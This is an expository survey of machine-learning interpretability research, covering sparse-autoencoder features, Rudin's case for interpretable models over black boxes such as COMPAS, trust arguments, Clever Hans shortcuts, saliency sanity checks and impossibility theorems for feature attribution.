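A feature's label can be too narrow if it is based on only one kind of text. On sums such as 36 + 59, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. The label "arithmetic problem with a 6 and a 9" would leave out other uses of the feature. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in references to scientific journals. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, was published in 1995, which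 is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This showed that the feature contributed to addition even where the text contained no sum.

Researchers can also overstate what a feature represents when they label it. According to the news site The Decoder, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept, such as "bridge", from finding an attitude to a proposition, such as a belief that the bridge is red or a desire to win. A feature for "rabbit" at a line break is a concept, and calling it a plan requires further evidence about what it does. The rhyme experiments supply some of that evidence, because changing the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

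### Simple rivals, and the hope of a complete account

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, they should help detect and change its behaviour. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods did better at both. Instructing the model in the prompt steered it better, and subtracting its average activity on texts without a concept from its average on texts with the concept gave a better way to detect that concept. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that a linear classifier trained on a model's raw activity recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

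These comparisons concern concepts that the researchers had already named and could illustrate with examples. Autoencoders need no such examples, so they could still help find something nobody was looking for, like the feature that adds 6 and 9 in journal references. But the results weaken the claim that autoencoder features are the model's true units of computation, because one would expect such units to be useful for controlling its behaviour.

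Kästner and Crook consider the objection that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain completely. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and that an abstract description is often enough. They answer the objection that this work requires too many resources by arguing that networks that solve the same hard task efficiently should tend to have similar mechanisms, so findings about one may apply to others. They are also more hopeful about explaining networks than brains, since researchers know every connection in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly.

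Full access helps only if people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model relies on it and no human could ever grasp it. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour, a view they call explanatory optimism. They do not argue that it is true, but point out that the field depends on it. Kästner and Crook are confident that scientists can invent new concepts where they lack them, as biologists have often done. This record is encouraging, but it comes from the organisms biologists have managed to understand, so it does not show that every network will be as manageable.

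Even with better features, an attribution graph would explain only one output token. Explaining a system that writes thousands of tokens, consults other programs and acts on the results would require very many graphs and an account of how the steps fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a model may not be enough to explain the system built around it.

The leading laboratories have responded in different ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), written jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, lists how to decompose a network among the unsolved problems. In March 2025, Anthropic's team presented its graphs as a tool for generating hypotheses, in a field "still in search of the right abstractions". In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models they had trained with most weights at zero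 to make circuits easier to isolate. The following month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from complete reverse engineering towards methods it could test on practical safety problems. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues wrote that there was still no general logic for getting from such findings to claims about mechanisms.

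## Simpler models or outcome testing in place of explanation

Research on mechanisms starts with a trained network and tries to explain how it works. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues that this is the wrong place to start for serious decisions about people, because developers could usually have built a model that people can read. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that anyone has to read the model, because people who ask for an explanation often want something else, such as fairness, and there may be a more direct way to check for it.

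### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin objects to training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and calling the result an explanation. If the second model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, because they could use the readable model instead. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

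A second model can also match the outputs while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate such a model fairly well by using race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this inference was a mistake. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and if its scores follow a curve as people get older while the fitted model allows only a straight line, race can pick up some of the difference. Rudin would call second models like this "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

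Rudin's argument works for a model that is supposed to replace the whole black box, but it does not cover true statements about part of the black box's behaviour. For example, "Changing the postcode never changes the output" could be exactly right about a network that nobody can read. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical, so a viewer can't learn from them why the network chose either label. Researchers have to test each method to find out whether its partial explanations are also false.

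### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
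4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, the list has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training cases the list gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list with a 33 per cent error rate would score 0.36, which beats the 0.40 of a ten-rule list with a 30 per cent error rate. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but the program uses theorems to discard most of them. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

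Another program, RiskSLIM, learns points systems like the ones doctors use. In one, a 22-year-old with three earlier arrests gets one point for being under 25 and another for having at least two arrests. Two points mean a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. A clerk can check this score by hand, but checking one based on 130 factors is much harder. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

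Readable models also make it easier to add information that the model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge reading the rule list can see that this factor is missing.

This is a strong case against buying a secret risk score, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin herself notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it.

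### Many good models

Rudin's more general argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one:

$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is a model's error and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of accuracy. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate closely, and then the simpler function belongs to the set too. Rudin's evidence that such sets are often large is that very different algorithms tend to get similar scores on the same data.

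The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that one exists. It is most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on things missing from the data. This is true of reoffending, so every method soon reaches a limit on accuracy, and many different models can reach it. For recognising objects in photographs, however, deep networks are far more accurate than any short rule list.

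A large Rashomon set also means that whether a particular person gets parole could depend on which model the developer picked, because two models that are each right about 70 people in 100 can disagree about as many as 60 of them. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But the prisoner could reasonably ask why they chose that one, and they could not justify the choice by its accuracy, since the other models are about as accurate.

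### Tables, images and language

Most of the evidence that simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones comes from tables in which each column already means something, such as age or debt. The pneumonia model that doctors could edit nearly matched the accuracy expected of a neural network. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable additive model, which was just as accurate and won a prize. In her earlier work on New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

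More recent comparisons mostly agree. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But deep learning for tables is improving. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It clearly outperformed the previous leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, so an interpretable model that matched those methods may no longer match the best available.

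Rudin's group changed the network instead for images, because a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Their prototype network learns typical parts of its training images, such as the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks the group built it from. This is better than an explanation added later, because the similarities determine the answer. But the earlier layers compute the similarities, and a viewer still can't tell whether two throats matched because of their colour, texture or background.

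*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to language and calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design". It sets three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a user. The model must use concepts as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user has time to work through, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions. Language models built on these principles performed as well as comparable opaque ones. The requirements restrict how the concept scores behave, but not how the network computes them from text. The result therefore suggests that developers can make the last part of a language model readable with little loss of performance, but Rudin asks for more than that from models used in court.

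Babic and colleagues are more pessimistic. They favour simple models where these work, but warn that an equally good simple model may be hard to find, or may not exist, for text, images and very large models. The two papers are compatible, because a network with a readable final stage is still far from simple.

### What makes a simple model readable

Rudin thinks interpretability means different things in different fields. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy*, looks for what readable models have in common. He asks only whether a person can grasp the function a model computes, which is roughly the subject of Zednik's what-questions.

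Linear models and decision trees are the standard examples of readable models, but people read the two differently. If a lender's linear model adds two points for every extra $1,000 of income, anyone who has seen this for one applicant knows it for all of them. A tree might first split applicants at an income of $40,000, then split the richer ones by their debts and the poorer ones by their savings. A reader can't infer how the tree treats one group from how it treats the other, so they have to start with the whole diagram. The only functions that both kinds of model can represent exactly are constants, which give everyone the same score.

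Räz also examines two more flexible kinds of model. Generalised additive models give each input its own curve but allow no interactions. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) allow interactions but use simple pieces such as $\max(0,\ x - t)$, where $t$ is a threshold. Deep networks use the same function, called ReLU, so their individual pieces are no harder to read than those of MARS. Deep networks are hard to interpret because of the number of pieces and the way they combine.

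Räz concludes that a model becomes harder to grasp as it gets more inputs, more parameters, more complicated curves for single inputs, or more complicated interactions. Deep networks do badly on all four. Other models do well on some and badly on others, and he finds no principled way to combine these into a single degree of interpretability.

This is a problem for a law that Rudin wants governments to consider, which would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors would require whoever deploys a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They expect this to rule out black boxes in nearly all such cases. A company can show that it tried to build an interpretable model and failed, but it can hardly prove that nobody else could succeed.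 A court would also have to decide whether, say, an additive model with 40 curves counts as interpretable. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, is easier to enforce.

A readable model can be large and still allow a short explanation of each decision. In another of Rudin's examples, a lender refuses a loan if any condition on a long list holds, such as "at least four bad past trades". A rejected applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her, which is the one the model used. However, if two conditions applied and the lender shows her only one, she could correct that one and still be refused.

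### Checking the goal directly

Krishnan thinks that people who talk of a black box problem treat the lack of one possible solution, interpretability, as if it were the problem. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. She thinks they should pursue those goals by whatever means work. For example, an auditor with no access to a hiring model's weights could submit each job application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how often the decision changes.

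She also separates causes from justifications. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, she compares tracing an input's path through a network to answering "Why did you say that?" with an account of how one's neurons fired. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

The main weakness of direct testing is that auditors find only the problems they think to look for. Caruana and colleagues discovered the odd effect of chest pain because they could read their pneumonia model. Krishnan could reply that reading a model is fine as one tool among others, but it is an unusually useful one because it can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for.

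### Medicines and judges

Alex London (2019) defended opaque models in medicine by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely instead on evidence that the drugs are safe and effective. Babic and colleagues add the example of paracetamol and argue that this trust depends on institutions, since people would not trust an approved drug if they believed that the regulator had no interest in protecting patients.

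The comparison with drugs supports opaque models only if they are tested as rigorously as drugs. A drug trial shows whether patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't, whereas a typical test score measures how often a model's predictions match existing records. Patients may do no better when doctors use the model. Its results may also be less likely than a drug's to carry over to other hospitals, because a model's input depends on the local scanners and on how staff fill in records, while a pill is the same everywhere.

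In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on, and harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. Good trials would help with the first problem. They help less when a doctor disagrees with a model about one patient and needs to know which of them has missed something.

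In another 2019 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people apply a double standard to humans and machines. Human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people who make them. We usually accept an explanation in terms of someone's beliefs and aims without asking what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that regulators should not require more than this kind of explanation from machines.

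Babic and colleagues make a similar point about American appeals courts. An appeals judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She does not try to find out what really motivated him, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor.

There are good reasons to treat machines differently, though. A flaw in a widely used model affects every court that uses it, while one judge's prejudice affects only the cases in that courtroom. Machines' errors are also harder to anticipate than people's. Few would have guessed that sticking a written label on an apple could make an image classifier misidentify the fruit. But researchers can rerun a model on the same case with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a judge. Even a single standard for both could therefore require much more testing of machines.

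### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Babic and colleagues think people affected by automated decisions need a right to justification more than a right to explanation. On the account they find most promising, a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. If the system is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it.

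Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, someone would compare his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the years he stands to gain with those of other patients. They then suppose that Tom is Black and 57th of 100 patients, and that the first 50 places went to White patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health and the rest to healthy Black patients in their twenties. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking. They want people to do this moral reasoning, because data about what most people believe cannot settle what is right.

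But a full justification depends partly on how the model works. Babic and colleagues suggest that race should perhaps never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. Nobody can assure Tom that it didn't without knowing what the algorithm responded to. Suppose it ranked him low because of his race, but his medical details would also have supported a low place. He would still have suffered discrimination, even though there is a good justification for his position. An appeals judge can review the trial judge's own reasons, whereas for an opaque model somebody else has to supply the reasons afterwards.

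One of their own examples illustrates the problem. It is an algorithm for allocating organs that is fully transparent and fair, except that it reduces patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Learning this would make people trust the algorithm less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. But people *should* trust this algorithm less, and they can find the flaw by reading it. A test of its outcomes would probably miss the flaw unless someone had recorded what cars the patients drove.

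### Baron on trust

Another common argument for explainable AI is that people cannot trust a system without an explanation. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, replies that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability, though some other kinds plausibly do.

Baron discusses several kinds of trust in the Philosopher's Zone episode *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If you trust someone to look after your cat, you may expect them to feel morally obliged to do it. It's not clear that an AI system can feel such an obligation, so this kind of trust seems misplaced. You can also trust a system by giving it authority over a decision, as with a power of attorney, and expecting it to work as its makers have promised. Baron thinks that merely relying on a system requires only evidence that it is accurate in varied conditions, which you can collect without examining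 its internal workings. If you found an alien device in a field and it kept recommending recipes you liked, you could reasonably rely on it even if nobody could ever explain it.

Ning Fan objected that opacity makes AI systems unsuitable to trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows, provided the trust has a sound inductive basis.

That condition is often hard to meet. You taste every recipe, so you soon find out if the device gets worse, and a mistake spoils only one dinner. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether someone it kept in prison would have reoffended if released. Baron also recognises that explanations have uses besides trust. If a government uses AI to work out that someone owes it money, that person needs an explanation that would help them challenge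 the decision.

### When conditions change after testing

A good record also supports a prediction only if new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a model correctly reads 95 per cent of scans from a hospital's old scanners but only 60 per cent of those from a new type. If 2 per cent of the test scans came from the new type, the model's test score is 94.3 per cent. If the hospital later takes half its scans on the new type, the same model's accuracy falls to 77.5 per cent.

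Testers can guard against this by scoring each type of scanner separately and continuing to check results after the model is in use. But they have to know which differences matter. Rudin cites John Zech and colleagues (2018), who noticed that their network for detecting pneumonia was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. Although she criticises explanation methods, she concedes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this.

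Readable models can also become outdated. If the police stop arresting people for minor drug offences, the rule "more than three prior offences" will describe a different group of people, and the three-rule list may become less accurate. But because the list is readable, a court can see which rules the change may have affected.

### When nobody agrees on what to measure

Direct testing requires a measure of the goal, and for discrimination there are several that conflict. Suppose a risk score flags 80 per cent of the people who are later arrested in each of two groups, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group are later arrested:

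| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and later arrested | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 10 | 4 |
| Share of those not arrested whom the score flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The score looks equally reliable for both groups, but among people who are not arrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups' arrest rates differ, no useful score that makes false alarms can equalise all three percentages. Krishnan complains that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, but an auditor who tests for fairness must first choose among several precise meanings of that word.

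Arrests are also a poor measure of crime, since they depend partly on where the police patrol. The three-rule list has this problem as much as COMPAS does. But anyone who reads the list can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record. Readers could not have learned this from an accuracy figure, and they can object to it without agreeing on how to measure fairness.

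Neither proposal is easy to apply to a general-purpose language model. No short list of rules can perform the same tasks, and users bring it tasks that no tester planned for, many of which have no agreed standard for a good answer. A hospital that uses such a model for one fixed task, such as sorting referral letters, can still run a proper trial of its performance on that task.

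## Whether explanations report what the model did

Developers can test a model's outcomes without explaining it, and for some tasks they can use a readable model instead. Anyone who does explain a deep network has to ask how faithful the explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output. Rudin's argument shows that a simpler model used to explain the whole network must be wrong somewhere. It doesn't establish how often heatmaps and other partial explanations are wrong, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed.

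### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was responding to small cues in the questioner's posture. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons.

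The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that passes a summary of local image patterns to a simple classifier. Both recognised horses well, but LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network and the lower left corner for the older model, where a tag named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

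The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the heatmap, but nobody would have known to try them without it.

Most horse pictures had no tag, so the older model must have had other ways of recognising horses. To find them, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps. One group highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The same procedure exposed a shortcut in the deep network. Software had padded the edges of the photographs because the network needed square inputs, and the network had learned to use the mostly plain blue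 padding in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

Models that learn without labels have similar faults. Such a model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Other developers build classifiers on these representations, so one fault can spread to many systems. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in several widely used models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

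They built a COVID-19 classifier on a model that had learned from medical images, using chest X-rays from two collections. Its overall accuracy was 88.6 per cent, with both classes counted equally. It made no mistakes on the collection that contained no COVID-19 cases. On the other collection, it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients who did not have the disease. To see why, the researchers examined how the underlying model measures the similarity of two images, which is the product of their representations:

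$$y = \langle \Phi(x),\ \Phi(x') \rangle$$

An extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the similarity score for two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. For two COVID-19 scans, the score came from printed annotations that appeared on both.

They found other shortcuts in general image models and in systems that detect manufacturing defects. CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched pictures of fish by the people in them. One defect detector, D2Neighbors, relied partly on very fine detail in the background. In each case, Kauffmann and colleagues changed the data so that the shortcut no longer helped. For CLIP and the defect detectors, they also tried a repair, either removing the internal features that responded most to text or blurring the input:

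| Model and task | Original data | Changed data | Changed data, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, types of fish (accuracy) | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish (accuracy) | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

F1 combines missed defects and false alarms in one score, and 1 is perfect. The only change for the defect detectors was a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed the fine detail. D2Neighbors then missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent.

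The repairs are strong evidence because they worked and the researchers had chosen them based on the explanations. The fish results are weaker evidence because an ordinary network trained with labels also lost two points on the changed fish pictures, so those pictures may be harder. The X-ray case has no comparable repair, and something other than the annotations could have caused some of the false alarms.

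Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that, in defect detection, every model studied sometimes relied on the wrong parts of the image.

### Heatmaps of a ruined network

A heatmap can expose a shortcut only if it depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained image network's weights with random ones and making the heatmap again. If the heatmap looked the same, it could not have depended on anything the network had learned. In one version of the test, they randomised the 17 blocks of a large network cumulatively, one more block at a time, starting at the output.

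Another test used a new network trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. A heatmap that reflects the relation between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the activity maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed. It passes the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Its pictures are sharp and attractive, but they hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model.

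In the heatmaps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several blocks were randomized. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input, so its outline appears even if the gradient is pure noise.

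### The dispute over the tests

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) soon questioned these results in *When Explanations Lie*. They found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers changed. In their own version, the method still ignored the last layer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network responds to it. A trained network also responds to it, because the digit determines the answer. A perfect explanation method could therefore give both networks the same heatmap. So they designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation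 now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The plain gradient also passed.

Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that once the test is fair, too many methods pass for it to help anyone choose between them. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

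Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomization test. But when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, LRP and guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods. They gave two reasons why the randomization test might mislead.

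One problem is that the test gives noisy methods high scores. A method that drew a new random picture every time would score very well, since its pictures before and after randomization would be unrelated. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

The other is that randomising the top of a network changes less than one might expect. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the early layers and $g$ for the later ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of plain water, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the water blank before and after $g$ is randomised. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers, so information can bypass a randomised layer. Randomising a layer in one such network left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores,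 so an explanation should stay similar too.

These objections mostly concern using the test to rank methods. A method still fails if its heatmaps stay the same after every weight is randomised. Recent work uses the test in roughly this limited way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026) ran them on a weather model to check that its software worked. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test but leaves out the image-similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

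### Why some backward rules ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues also found a mathematical reason for some of the failures. It applies to LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the setting that deep Taylor decomposition justifies. This rule passes only positive relevance down through the network, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector toward the same direction.

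A two-neuron example shows the effect. Suppose that in every layer the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. To explain the answer "cat", all the relevance starts at the first neuron, and to explain "dog" it starts at the second:

| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
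| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap shrinks to three tenths of its size at each layer. After ten layers it is about 0.000006, and the two explanations are practically the same. In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer, and convolutions slow the shrinking because each neuron connects only to nearby neurons. But when Sixt and colleagues used this rule on a photograph, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

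To measure the problem, they started with random relevance scores and checked whether these ended up pointing in the same direction. The scores did so under most of the modified backward rules, including LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which Montavon and colleagues had preferred for handwritten digits. The exceptions were the plainest form of LRP, which amounts to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores influence each other. Using the plain rule in the last layers and another rule below helped only partly, because the later layers could then strengthen or weaken regions of the heatmap but could not change the details within them.

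This may explain why LRP does well when researchers remove pixels and badly when they randomise weights. If a photograph contains a single object, a heatmap that always highlights the object will include the pixels that matter, whichever class it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because the usual test images show one object each. The horse classifier that relied on a tag was not a deep network, so LRP had few layers in which to lose information, and its success there is poor evidence that it works on networks with 50 layers.

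### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same refused loan, one with bankruptcy as a factor towards refusal and the other with it as a factor against.

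The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they listed the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. In most comparisons between two methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both lists. With photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches and ranked them very similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

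The methods appeared to agree more on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, but the comparison used each method's top five features out of only seven. Any two such sets share at least three features, and random sets share about 71 per cent of their features on average. Even on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

In another study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

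Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things, as they did on the small network with two inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative only when the methods compute the same quantity. Agreement can also mislead, since two methods may agree just because their formulas are nearly the same.

Even a single method can give different attribution scores for the same predictions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces part of this variation to the choice of baseline and to data preparation. Suppose a model's output is twice a person's age. For someone aged 40, gradient times input assigns 80 points to age. If the developer first subtracts the average age, also 40, from the input and adds 80 to the output to compensate, every prediction stays the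 same, but this person's age now gets zero points.

### A theorem about feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some of this trouble is unavoidable for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. It is *linear* if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near a given input and quite differently elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks.

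Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input may do no better than by guessing. With a single feature, one can see why. Completeness then fixes the SHAP score:

$$\phi(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

Suppose two models predict the risk that a borrower will default, in per cent, from the size of the debt. All five debts are equally common:

| Debt (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
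|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Both models have an average output of 30, and both give a borrower who owes $3,000 a risk of 40. SHAP therefore gives her debt a score of +10 under both. But paying off $1,000 would lower her risk by 10 points under model A and raise it by 10 under model B. Any rule that infers from this score whether less debt would lower her risk is therefore wrong about one of the models.

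With many features, the argument relies more on linearity. Changing the model near the borrower alters her scores, but if the class of models is rich enough, a change elsewhere can cancel that effect, so that her scores stay the same even though the model behaves differently around her.

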